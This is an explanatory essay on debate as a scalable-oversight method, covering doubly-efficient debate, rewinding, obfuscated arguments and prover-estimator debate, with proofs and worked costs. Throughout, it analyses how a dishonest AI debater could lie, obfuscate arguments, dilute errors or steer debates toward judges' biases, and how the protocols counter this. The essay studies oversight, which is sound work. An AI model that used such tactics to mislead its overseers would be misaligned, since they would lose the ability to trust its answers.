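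Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher instructs Alice to find the relevant studies and exclude any with clear methodological flaws. She then has to keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement. At each such step:

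1. Alice states the probability $\hat p$ that a person would say "yes". For one study, she says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1. Separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, so neither debater can see the other's number before choosing its own.
3. The debaters add the numbers and drop the whole-number part. The answer is "yes" if the result is at most $\hat p$, and "no" otherwise. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.85, the sum is 1.47, which leaves 0.47. This is less than 0.75, so the answer is "yes" and Alice excludes the study.
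4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that $\hat p$ is wrong.

If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the program's final output. If Bob stops it, the judge asks many people the disputed question and compares the share who say "yes" with $\hat p$. Alice wins if the two are close enough.

The joint draw is fair as long as one debater is honest. If Bob's number is random and independent of Alice's, every result between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever number she contributes. She can influence the outcome only through the probabilities she states, and Bob can challenge any of those.

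### Small errors that add up

Bob cannot detect a very small error in a probability, and Alice may be able to make one at every step. The damage from these errors depends on the program.

Suppose a program collects yes-or-no answers from a million people, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of coming out wrong. The share who say "yes" hardly changes. But if the program reports whether the *number* of "yes" answers is odd or even, a single wrong answer reverses the result. With $T$ answers, the probability that the report is wrong is

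$$\frac{1-(1-2/T)^T}{2}\approx 0.43.$$

Errors of size $1/T$ have made the output almost as unreliable as a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to ask for a statistic this sensitive to errors, since any real survey contains small ones.

They exclude programs of this kind with a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how sensitive a program is to small changes in people's answers. Let $\mathcal O$ be the true human-judgement oracle. A program $M$ is *$K$-Lipschitz* if, for every other oracle $\mathcal O'$,

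$$\max_x\left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal O'}(x)=1]\right| < K\max_z\left|\Pr[\mathcal O(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

Here $x$ is the program's input and $z$ is a question to a person. If no answer's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the program's chance of outputting "yes" changes by less than $K\delta$. For a program that returns one random person's answer, $K$ is about 1. For the odd-or-even program with a million answers, $K$ is more than 400,000.

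Suppose a $K$-Lipschitz program gives the right answer with probability above 2/3. Debate with stated probabilities then has costs

$$P_{\text{time}}=O(K^2T\log T),\qquad V_{\text{time}}=O(K^2+l\log T),\qquad q=O(K^2),$$

with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. In the proof, a debate in which every stated probability is within $1/d$ of the truth amounts to running the program with a slightly different group of people. By the Lipschitz condition, the difference changes the program's chance of saying "yes" by less than $K/d$. The authors set $d$ to $150K$, rounded up, which keeps this below 1/150. Most of the remaining drop from 2/3 to 3/5 allows for unlucky samples.

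If an honest debater wins only 60% of the time, the developer can get a more reliable verdict by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. With about 130 repetitions, the majority verdict is correct 99% of the time.

### Twenty million answers

The number of human answers is constant in the sense that it doesn't depend on $T$. It can still be very large. With $K=1$, the printed protocol has $d=150$, and if Bob stops the debate, the judge collects

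$$192\,d^2\ln 100 = 192\times 22{,}500\times 4.605\approx 19.9\text{ million}$$

answers to a single question. (The paper writes "log", but the proof uses a bound based on powers of $e$, so the logarithm is natural.) At a minute per answer, this would take about 330,000 hours.

The judge needs so many answers because the permitted error is small. Alice wins only if her stated probability is within $1/(4d)$, or 1/600, of the share the judge finds. If she says 75%, the share must fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. Even an ordinary poll with that margin of error would need about 270,000 answers.

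A developer could skip the debate and have a person answer every question the program asks, which takes at most $T$ answers. For a program with a million steps, the debate could require 20 times as many human answers as it was meant to replace. With these constants, the debate is sure to save human effort only when the program asks people more than about 20 million questions. The number of answers the debate could require also grows with the square of $K$, so it would be about two billion for a program with $K=10$. But the judge asks people nothing if Bob doesn't stop the debate.

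Each honest debater does even more work, drawing $192\,d^2\ln(100T)$ samples from its own predictions at every uncertain step. For a million steps, this is about 80 million samples per step, or 80 trillion in all.

The proof uses these numbers, but a practical version could probably use smaller ones. Google DeepMind also published a proof of the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* verifies that the protocol gives the right answer and counts its oracle queries, but leaves out memory and all other running time. It also draws random numbers from an outside source instead of from the debaters, and requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate. Its constants differ from the paper's, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". Irving (2023) announced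 the Lean proof in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, where he called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

### Whether one AI system would be enough

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Equal ability matters less in doubly-efficient debate, because an honest debater who can run the program beats even a liar with unlimited computation. The objection about truthfulness is stronger, because if Bob never learns to stop the debate, the judge accepts whatever output Alice's false probabilities produce. The theorem shows that an honest Bob would win, which gives him a reason to stop the debate, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a Bob.

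Chen and colleagues don't need Bob when the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers changes. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%. A false output then requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, so a judge who checks 500 of them at random will find a wrong one more than 99% of the time. The AI system must send short numerical summaries of its answers in advance, so that it can't change the answers after learning which ones the judge will check.

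In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) have the judge save the AI system's state and restore it before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions, much as in cross-examination. They tested this protocol on robust computations with up to 67 million oracle queries, using a simple classifier of handwritten digits in place of a human. The judge needed a median of about 76 queries. For the largest computations, checking the result took an eighth as long as running the computation directly, but for those with fewer than about seven million queries, checking was slower.

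The digit classifier always gives the same answer to the same question, so the gap between 76 queries and 20 million is not a fair measure of the two approaches. When answers are fixed in this way, a debate needs only one query and doesn't need robustness. A contract that a single bad clause can ruin is not robust, so the judge needs Bob to point to the clause, as with the one bad letter among $2^{100}$. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no protocol with a single AI system can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle.

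### Plans that Alice writes herself

In the caffeine example, the researcher supplied the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a case where the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice has to write a plan, justify each part and carry it out. The plan and its justification form a *witness*, like the finished exam timetable that proves a "yes" in NP. A program goes through the witness and queries people on whether each part is clearly correct, and the debaters argue about that program as before. The work required stays essentially the same.

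If no plan would survive full human scrutiny, Alice's plan must fail somewhere, and Bob can find where it fails by running the program. If a good plan exists, the theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has it. The time limit applies to her defence of the plan but not to her search for it, which may take much longer, just as making a timetable is harder than checking one.

When human answers are random, the witness version covers problems in MA with access to a human oracle, provided the checking program meets the Lipschitz condition. Barnes and Christiano also arrived at MA when they informally estimated what people could learn from polynomial-time debaters.

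### How well the debaters must know people

Both protocols give the debaters free access to the human-judgement oracle. In practice, an honest debater has to predict people's answers almost perfectly. In the version where everyone agrees, Alice loses if Bob notices a single wrong prediction. Suppose a transcript contains 100,000 questions for humans and she predicts each answer with 99.99% accuracy. She will make about ten mistakes on average, and her chance of making none is about 1 in 22,000.

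The version with probabilities tolerates only very small errors. In the proof for $K=1$, an honest Alice estimates each probability to within $1/(8d)$, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. A model may be able to predict that most people would find a study flawed, but not whether the share is 75% or 76%. If its estimate is off by a full point, an opponent can stop the debate at that estimate and almost certainly win.

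Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may assume too much of AI systems. They leave open whether debaters whose predictions are only approximately correct could still win with an honest strategy. A computation that tolerated many wrong answers would help, but the judge would also need a rule that did not penalize Alice for a single harmless mistake.

### Arguments too long to write out

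The most serious limitation is that Alice must be able to write out a complete argument in steps that people can judge. The theorems reduce the number of steps a person has to check, but not the length of the argument. Any argument a person could follow may also need far more steps than a model took to reach its answer.

For example, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a hypothetical model that has learned a rule of thumb from its training data. The model can apply the rule in very few steps, but an argument that justified the rule to a person might be as long as the whole data set. The honest debater could not then carry out the $O(T\log T)$ steps it needs, even though the judge would still have to check only one.

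One reply relies on the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, the hypothesis that a standard model of a computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, so a version of the reasoning that people can check should be only polynomially longer than the original. According to the post, this is right, but a polynomial can be enormous, such as $n^{100}$. Even a cubic slow-down would turn a million steps of the model's reasoning into $10^{18}$ steps for people to judge.

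Another limit of the reply is that checking a computation doesn't establish that its answer is right. A neural network's computation consists of simple arithmetic, and a person could check any one multiplication. A debate over those multiplications could therefore establish that the network produced a certain answer. To conclude that the answer was right, a person would also need to accept the network's method as a good way to answer the question.

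A recursive debate would expand only the disputed parts of the model's own short argument, but that would bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their paper by asking whether some intermediate model could give the honest debater an efficient winning strategy without requiring a complete argument that people can check.

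## Prover-estimator debate and probabilities in place of a search for flaws

When Alice obfuscates, Bob knows that one of her subclaims is false but not which one. In earlier recursive debates he had to choose one to dispute, and he usually chose wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that Bob should instead estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and that Alice should choose where the debate continues. They call this *prover-estimator debate*, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. The debate expands only one branch of the argument, so Alice doesn't have to write out the whole argument, which doubly-efficient debate requires.

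Estimating how likely a flaw is can be easier than finding one. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrates this with a review of a software change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer may be unable to point to a faulty line, but can often say which parts look risky and ask for tests of them.

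### Rules and rewards

The debaters and the judge agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. For a proof, the rule might be "every step must be true". For a survey of published papers, it might be "most of them must support the claim". In the corrected version of July 2026, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
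2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
4. Bob gives a *joint distribution* over their answers, which is a probability for each of the $2^q$ possible combinations of true and false.
5. A trusted source of random numbers draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the rule turns it into a "yes" or "no" for the current claim.
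6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's distribution already implies a probability for it.
7. After $d$ rounds of steps 2 to 6, Alice comments on Bob's probability for the last claim, and a person judges that claim.

The person judges only the last claim. Copies of Alice that have not seen the debate supply the evidence for it, so her evidence for all the possible last claims forms one fixed proof, as in cross-examination.

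The rounds count down from $d$ to 0, and the person's judgement comes in round 0. In round $k$, let $p_k$ be Bob's probability for the current claim. Let $a_k$ be 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Let $m_k$ be 1 if the random draw gives "yes" for the claim and 0 if it gives "no". In round 0, $m_0$ is the person's verdict instead. Alice receives

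$$R_k = r^k\,a_k\,(m_k-p_k),\qquad r=\frac1\rho.$$

At the start, she also receives $r^{d+1}$ if a random draw with Bob's opening probability agrees with her answer. Bob's payoff is minus the sum of her rewards. The number $\rho$ limits how much errors can grow as they move up the argument. If $\rho$ is 3, errors of one percentage point in the subclaims change the probability of the claim above by at most three points.

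Until round 0, the rewards compare Bob's estimates only with one another. Suppose he gives a claim a 70% probability, but his distribution over its subclaims implies 50%. Alice then gains an average of 0.2 times the weight $r^k$ if she said "too high", and loses the same amount if she said "too low".

The weights grow towards the end because Bob can dilute a false estimate. Suppose six of nine papers support a hypothesis, and Alice correctly claims that most do. Bob knows she is right, but gives her claim a probability of 70% to reduce her opening reward. He can stay consistent in the next round by giving a 30% chance that two of the six papers, chosen at random, don't support the hypothesis, since the remaining four would not be a majority. Each of the six papers then has a probability of 90% instead of 100%, so his error has shrunk from 0.3 on the claim to 0.1 on each paper.

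If all the weights were equal, Bob would save 0.3 on the opening reward and lose only 0.1 when a person checked one of the papers. With $\rho=3$ and $d=1$, the weights are 1/9 for the opening reward and 1 for the person's judgement. Bob then saves about 0.03 and loses 0.1, so he does better by giving an honest estimate from the start.

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten intervals and claims that none contains a prime factor of RSA-2048. One interval does contain the smaller factor, but she places the boundaries so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten.

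If Bob had to name the false subclaim, as in the older protocol, he would succeed one time in ten, and less often with every further round.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob runs the primality test and gives Alice's answer a probability of 0. He then gives a probability of 10% to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. All ten subclaims must be true for a "yes", so every draw gives "no". This matches his earlier estimate of 0, and Alice earns nothing in this round whatever she says.

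She now has to pick an interval. Bob's distribution gives each one a 90% chance of being free of factors. Suppose a person can settle the interval she picks, so this is the last round. Her rewards are:

| Alice says that 90% is | No factor in the interval (9 times in 10) | Factor in the interval (1 time in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
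| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

Nine of Bob's ten estimates are off by only 0.1. The tenth is off by 0.9, but Alice could exploit it only if she knew where the factor was. Because she doesn't know, she can't gain from the lie that her ignorance used to protect.

If Alice instead splits her chosen interval into ten smaller ones, Bob can use the same approach. He gives a 90% chance that all ten are free of factors and a 1% chance to each of the ten cases where exactly one interval contains a factor. Each smaller interval then has a 99% chance of being free of factors, so his error is only 0.01 for any interval that doesn't contain the factor.

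Bob needs the joint distribution to express what he knows. If he gave each subclaim an independent 90% chance, all ten would be true with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. This would contradict his opening estimate of 0, and Alice could gain the difference by saying "too low".

If the number really were prime and Bob expressed the same doubts, Alice could say "too low" about any interval and always gain 0.1, because every interval would be free of factors. Bob therefore loses reward for falsely complaining that a flaw must be hidden somewhere, but loses nothing on average when the complaint is true, so the judge no longer has to tell true complaints from false ones.

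The example assumes that Alice knows no more than Bob. If she had made the number by multiplying two primes, she could pick the interval with the factor, say "too high", and gain 0.9 for exposing her own false argument. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that both debaters should be the same or similar models and Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or her context. He expects a stronger or very different Alice to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against. In the formal model, Bob can call Alice's strategy as a subroutine to find out which interval she would choose.

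### Estimates that pass every test

Bob's 90% is wrong about every interval, since each one either contains the factor or doesn't, but it is still the best estimate for anyone who cannot find the factor. The proof uses *outcome indistinguishability* to extend this idea to any argument. Dwork, Kim and colleagues developed the concept in a 2020 paper of the same name, for programs that make predictions about individuals.

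Suppose a program estimates each cancer patient's chance of surviving five years, and a medical board audits it. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board cannot tell which it has received.

Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient method can separate the two groups. A program that assigns every patient a 50% chance of survival will pass every efficient test, even though it is wrong about every patient.

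In the debate, the true answers to Alice's subclaims take the place of what really happened to the patients, and Bob's distribution takes the place of the program. Let $x$ be everything that Bob sees in a round, drawn from the distribution $\mu$ of situations that come up. Let $z$ be a combination of answers, $g(x)$ the correct combination and $h(x)$ Bob's distribution. A test $f$ gives a score between −1 and 1. Bob's estimates are *indistinguishable* from the truth, with tolerance $\delta$, if every test in a chosen family satisfies

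$$\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;z\sim g(x)}\,f(x,z,h(x))\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;z\sim h(x)}\,f(x,z,h(x))\;\right|<\delta.$$

The left-hand average uses the true answers, and the right-hand average uses answers drawn from Bob's distribution. The family consists of the tests that a small circuit can compute with a few calls to Alice's strategy.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four kinds of auditor: one sees only the files and outcomes, a second also sees the program's prediction for each patient, a third can question the program about other patients, and a fourth can read its code. The tests in the debate proof are like the second auditor, because they have access to Bob's estimates for the subclaims at hand. If every such test is a circuit of size $s$ and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$, a program of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ can pass them all, however complicated the truth is.

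Bob could need much more computation if the tests could question him about any other claim. Dwork and colleagues show that a program facing such tests may have to be larger than any fixed polynomial in $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Their proof assumes that counting groups of mutually connected points in a network is as hard as it appears.

### Why Alice cannot profit from a lie

Let $c$ be the fraction of questions that Alice answers correctly. The soundness theorem in Brown-Cohen and colleagues states that for every strategy of Alice's and every $\eta>0$, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average total reward below

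$$\frac{c}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta.$$

The first term comes from the opening reward, which Alice receives when her answer agrees with a draw from Bob's opening estimate. A test can check whether the two agree, so the chance that they do is almost the same as $c$, her chance of agreeing with the truth.

In the later rounds, the proof replaces the answers drawn from Bob's distribution with the true answers. A test can also compute Alice's reward for the round, so the replacement changes her average reward by less than $\delta$. With the true answers, the rule always gives the correct verdict on the current claim. Apart from the weight, her reward is now

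$$a_k\,(\text{correct verdict}-p_k),$$

which is positive only if she has found a real error in the estimate Bob made one round earlier. But picking a subclaim and saying whether its estimate is too high or too low is itself a test of Bob's earlier distribution. Bob passes that test too, so she gains less than another $\delta$.

Alice therefore gains less than $2\delta$ in each round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add these bounds to get $(2d+1)\delta$ for the whole debate, including the opening, and set $\delta=\eta/(2d+1)$.

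The theorem holds however a claim is split, even if neither debater can answer the subclaims. The matching guarantee, that an honest prover should earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, requires a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer. Under those conditions, and if $\eta$ is small enough, she loses about a fifth of her reward by lying on a fifth of the questions.

The proof also treats the person's verdict as correct. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people consistently underrated claims with a negative tone. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could steer the debate towards one that people misjudge. If Bob predicted the person's verdict, he might contradict his estimate from the previous round. If he stayed consistent, he would lose in the last round. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. It could make the answer wrong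 even if people judged every leaf of the fully expanded argument.

### Building Bob's strategy one correction at a time

To prove that suitable estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure for constructing them:

1. Start with a Bob who gives all $2^q$ combinations the same probability for every set of subclaims.
2. Look for a test in the family that distinguishes his estimates from the truth by at least $\delta$.
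3. If there is none, stop.
4. Otherwise, shift his probabilities slightly in the direction that the test indicates, and adjust them so that they are again positive and add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose, for example, that each subclaim is that some large number is prime, and half of these numbers are even. At first Bob gives each subclaim a 50% chance. One test gives a score of 1 if the number is even and the answer is "prime", and 0 otherwise. Its average score is 0.25 with Bob's answers and 0 with the true answers, so the correction lowers Bob's probability for even numbers. Later corrections might do the same for multiples of 3, then for multiples of 5. If Alice can run a full primality test, Bob's estimates will become nearly perfect. If the subclaims are instead about the ten intervals of the factoring example, and no test can locate the factor, his estimates will settle near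 90% for each interval, because that is how often such a subclaim is true.

The procedure is a form of *online gradient descent*, a method that corrects an estimate in small steps as new errors come to light. It has to stop because each correction brings Bob closer to the truth. We can measure his distance from the truth by

$$\Phi=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\sum_z\big(g(x,z)-h(x,z)\big)^2,$$

where $g(x,z)$ is 1 for the correct combination and 0 for the others, and $h(x,z)$ is Bob's probability for $z$. At the start, $\Phi$ is less than 1. A correction with step size $s$ lowers it by at least $2s\delta-s^22^q$. The first part is the progress from moving in the right direction, and the second allows for overshooting. The adjustment in step 4 cannot increase the distance. With $s=\delta/2^q$, each correction lowers $\Phi$ by at least $\delta^2/2^q$. Since $\Phi$ cannot fall below 0, there can be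 at most

$$T=\frac{2^q}{\delta^2}$$

corrections. For $q=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is about ten million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use steps that shrink over time and get the same bound up to a constant factor.

The finished Bob is a circuit that starts from equal probabilities and applies the corrections in order. Each correction requires a test score for all $2^q$ combinations, so the circuit evaluates tests about $2^{2q}/\delta^2$ times. A test takes a circuit of size $O(nq)$, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. The proof allows a further factor of $2^q$ for writing out the whole distribution. Substituting $\delta=\eta/(2d+1)$ gives a circuit of size

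$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

in which any gate may call Alice's strategy.

The bound on Bob's effort can be very large, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to Alice's. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Suppose $q=10$, $d=3$, $\rho=4$ and the question is 1,000 bits long. Always answering correctly is worth 1/256 to Alice. To make her worse off for lying on 5% of questions, $\eta$ must be below $0.05/256$, or about 0.0002. The bound is then about $2.5\times10^{21}$, before any constant factor. The whole argument has only 1,000 leaves, so checking them all would take far less computation.

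The theorem is more useful for showing how Bob's size grows than for small debates like this one. But $\eta$ must shrink in proportion to $1/\rho^{d+1}$, so even for questions of a fixed length, the bound on his size grows like $\rho^{2d}$ as the debate gets deeper. The number of leaves grows like $q^d$, so the bound can improve on checking every leaf only if $\rho^2$ is less than $q$. In this example $\rho^2$ is 16 and $q$ is 10, so extra depth wouldn't help. This is only an upper bound, and a much smaller Bob may exist.

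### An estimator that exists but may be hard to find

The procedure for building Bob requires the true answers, both to tell whether a test distinguishes his estimates from the truth and to decide which way to correct them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm "cannot be run", because finding the true answers takes exponential computation. Once built, the circuit can run without them, because it contains only the list of tests and the direction of each correction.

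A small program can exist without anyone being able to write it. For example, a program that prints the smaller factor of RSA-2048 needs only a print instruction and a number of about 300 digits, but nobody knows those digits.

The medical board's problem is easier in this respect because Dwork and colleagues can learn their predictor from past patients, whose five-year survival is on record. Debate is meant for questions with no such record. In a small experiment with language models in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained their estimator on subclaims that a stronger model had labeled true or false. A developer whose most capable model is taking part in the debate has no stronger model to provide those labels.

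Jacob Pfau asked in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post whether proving that small circuits for Bob exist might be too weak a result to matter in practice. The result does remove one obstacle: in the older protocol, there may be no small Bob who reliably wins factoring debates, and if there isn't, no amount of training could produce one. Prover-estimator debate guarantees that a Bob who does well enough exists, with a known limit on his size. Training would still have to find him from the rewards alone, and the proof doesn't show that it can.

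### Averages over questions and a fixed Alice

The soundness theorem limits Alice's *average* reward over the distribution of questions. In the factoring example, an Alice who always says "too low" gains 0.1 in nine debates out of ten, although her claim is false in all nine, and loses 0.9 in the tenth. The judge therefore can't tell from the reward in a single debate who was right. The reward is useful for training only because it favours correct answers over many debates.

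An average also gives little protection against rare lies. If Alice lies on one question in 10,000, she loses at most 0.01% of her reward. For the theorem to show that even these lies lower her reward, $\eta$ would have to be 500 times smaller than for lies on 5% of questions, which makes the bound on Bob's circuit size 250,000 times larger. The average from training may also no longer apply if users ask different kinds of questions.

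Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that an average-case analysis was necessary. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a later paper by Brown-Cohen and three other researchers, describes a different protocol for the same class of problems. This protocol's guarantee holds for each individual question, although Bob may need to repeat the debate many times to catch a lie.

The order of commitment also matters, because the Bob in the theorem depends on Alice's strategy. The construction corrects his estimates on the claims that come up when a particular Alice plays, using tests that call that Alice. Suppose he has adapted to an Alice who divides the numbers into ten equally likely intervals, and she then moves the boundaries so that the first interval has a 50% chance of containing the factor. If Bob still gives that interval a 90% chance of containing no factor, she can pick it, say "too high",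 and gain 0.4 on average.

For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse the game as a Stackelberg game with Alice as the leader. Committing first does not hurt an honest Alice whose arguments meet the conditions, because the same truthful strategy earns her reward against every Bob. Bob has to follow because he needs to know Alice's strategy. If he committed first, Alice could look for errors in his estimates that no earlier Alice had exploited, and the theorem would not limit what she could gain from them.

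## Stability and the price of accepting only robust arguments

Soundness limits the reward Alice can get by lying, but training favours honesty only if she can get a higher reward by telling the truth. In prover-estimator debate, this is guaranteed only when her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim only slightly. If the argument isn't stable, Bob can deny a true claim and spread his error over the subclaims, making the error in each so small that a person who checks one hardly notices it.

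### How far an error can spread

Suppose Alice splits a claim into $q$ subclaims with correct answers $z^*=(z^*_1,\ldots,z^*_q)$, and a rule $M$ turns the answers into a verdict on the claim. Bob gives a joint distribution $D$ over the answers. The *marginal* probability of a subclaim is the one that $D$ implies for it when we ignore all the others. The argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, for every $D$ and every error $e$,

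$$\Pr_{z\sim D}[z_i\neq z_i^*]\le e\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr_{z\sim D}[M(z)\neq M(z^*)]\le\rho e.$$

Suppose 40 of 60 papers support a hypothesis, and the claim is that most of the 60 do. To deny it, Bob has to put all his probability on combinations in which at least ten of the 40 don't support the hypothesis, since 30 out of 60 is not a majority. If he picks the ten at random, each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being picked. He therefore needs an error of only 25 percentage points on each of the 40 to move the claim from certain to impossible, so $\rho$ is 4.

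For a proof in which all $q$ steps must hold, Bob can divide his doubt among the $q$ combinations where exactly one step fails. An error of $1/q$ on each step is then enough to deny the whole proof, so $\rho=q$. In simple cases like these, $\rho$ is the number of true subclaims divided by the number that would have to be false to change the verdict:

| Rule | True subclaims | How many must fail | $\rho$ |
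|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 is enough | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Most of 60 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Most of 60 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| All of 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Most of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The value of $\rho$ depends on the correct answers as well as the rule. If a 20-step proof has a false step, $\rho$ is 1, because Bob must misreport every false step to make the proof look valid. Long proofs are therefore fragile only when every step is correct.

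Stability turns out to be the same thing as *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the theory of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A *sensitive block* is a set $B$ of answers whose reversal changes the verdict. Give each sensitive block a weight $w_B\ge 0$, so that the blocks containing any one answer have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

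$$\max\sum_B w_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Let $e\,w_B$ be the probability Bob gives to the combination in which exactly the answers in $B$ are wrong. The constraint then limits his error on each subclaim to $e$, and the sum of these probabilities over all $B$ is his chance of a wrong verdict. The maximum of that chance is $e$ times the fractional block sensitivity, so an argument is $\rho$-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most $\rho$.

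### What an honest prover can count on

In the completeness proof, Alice's strategy is to answer the question correctly and split each claim into a $\rho$-stable argument. In every round she says "too low" if the current claim is true and "too high" if it is false. She then picks the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

Let $e_k$ be the error in Bob's probability for the claim that comes up in round $k$. If that claim is true, Bob's probability for it is $1-e_k$. All his errors on its subclaims are at most $e_{k-1}$, the error on the one Alice picks, so a random draw from his distribution gives "yes" with probability at least $1-\rho e_{k-1}$. Her average reward for the round is therefore at least

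$$r^k\big[(1-\rho e_{k-1})-(1-e_k)\big]=r^k e_k-r^{k-1}e_{k-1},$$

because $r=1/\rho$. A false claim gives the same bound, with both signs reversed. Alice also receives $r^{d+1}(1-e_d)$ on average for her opening answer and $e_0$ when a person judges the last claim. Over the whole debate she earns at least

$$r^{d+1}(1-e_d)+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(r^ke_k-r^{k-1}e_{k-1}\right)+e_0 .$$

Each term in the sum cancels part of the next, which leaves $r^de_d-e_0$. The $e_0$ from the last round cancels the rest, and the total is

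$$r^{d+1}+(r^d-r^{d+1})\,e_d\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

The inequality holds because $\rho$ is at least 1 whenever wrong subclaims can change the verdict at all. Bob can only add to Alice's reward by opening with a false estimate. (In the revised paper, the printed sum has the wrong sign and index on the term for the last round, but the result is correct.)

With $\rho=4$ and $d=2$, an honest Alice is guaranteed at least 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose Bob assigns her true claim a probability of 20%. He can stay consistent by shrinking his error from 0.8 to 0.2 and then to 0.05. He saves about 0.012 on the opening but loses 0.05 when a person judges the last claim, so Alice ends up with 0.053.

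Suppose Alice's arguments are 20-step proofs, but the weights are still those for $\rho=4$. Bob can shrink his error from 0.8 to 0.04 and then to 0.002 without contradicting himself. Alice receives 0.003 for the opening and 0.002 at the end, together about a third of what she would get from an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying. Weights set for $\rho=20$ would prevent this, but they would cut Alice's guaranteed reward to 1/8,000.

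### The equilibrium theorem

Completeness and soundness together show that Alice answers almost every question correctly at equilibrium. Choose a small $\varepsilon$, and suppose that:

1. Alice has a strategy that splits almost every question into $\rho$-stable arguments and correctly answers every subclaim in them, down to the evidence for the last one.
2. Bob can use any circuit of the size in the soundness theorem, with $\eta=\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$.
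3. The debaters are at an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, where the tolerance $\alpha$ is less than $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$.

Alice is then correct on more than $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions.

To derive this, let $\gamma$ be the share of questions she gets wrong. By soundness, some Bob would hold her average reward to $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$. The Bob she actually faces does within $\alpha$ of his best, so she earns at most $\alpha$ more than that. By completeness, she could switch to the honest strategy and earn at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$, where $2\varepsilon$ allows for questions on which she has no suitable argument. At equilibrium the switch gains her at most $\alpha$, so

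$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}-\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta+\alpha\right)\le\alpha .$$

Multiplying by $\rho^{d+1}$ and rearranging gives

$$\gamma\le 2\varepsilon+\eta\,\rho^{d+1}+2\alpha\,\rho^{d+1}<2\varepsilon+\varepsilon+2\varepsilon=5\varepsilon .$$

The theorem's conditions are demanding. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, it guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions, but each debater must be within 0.00004 of its best possible reward. These conditions allow Alice to have no suitable argument on 2% of questions only if she recognises those questions. She can then say "about right" in every round, which guarantees her at least 0. If she doesn't recognise them, she may lose a whole point on each, and the allowed share falls to about one in 12,800.

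Alice must also be able to answer her own subclaims, for a reason Irving gave in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Without this condition, she could turn a question into a polynomial, as in the proof that IP = PSPACE, and use its values at many points as independent evidence. The argument would be stable, but Alice could not compute the values.

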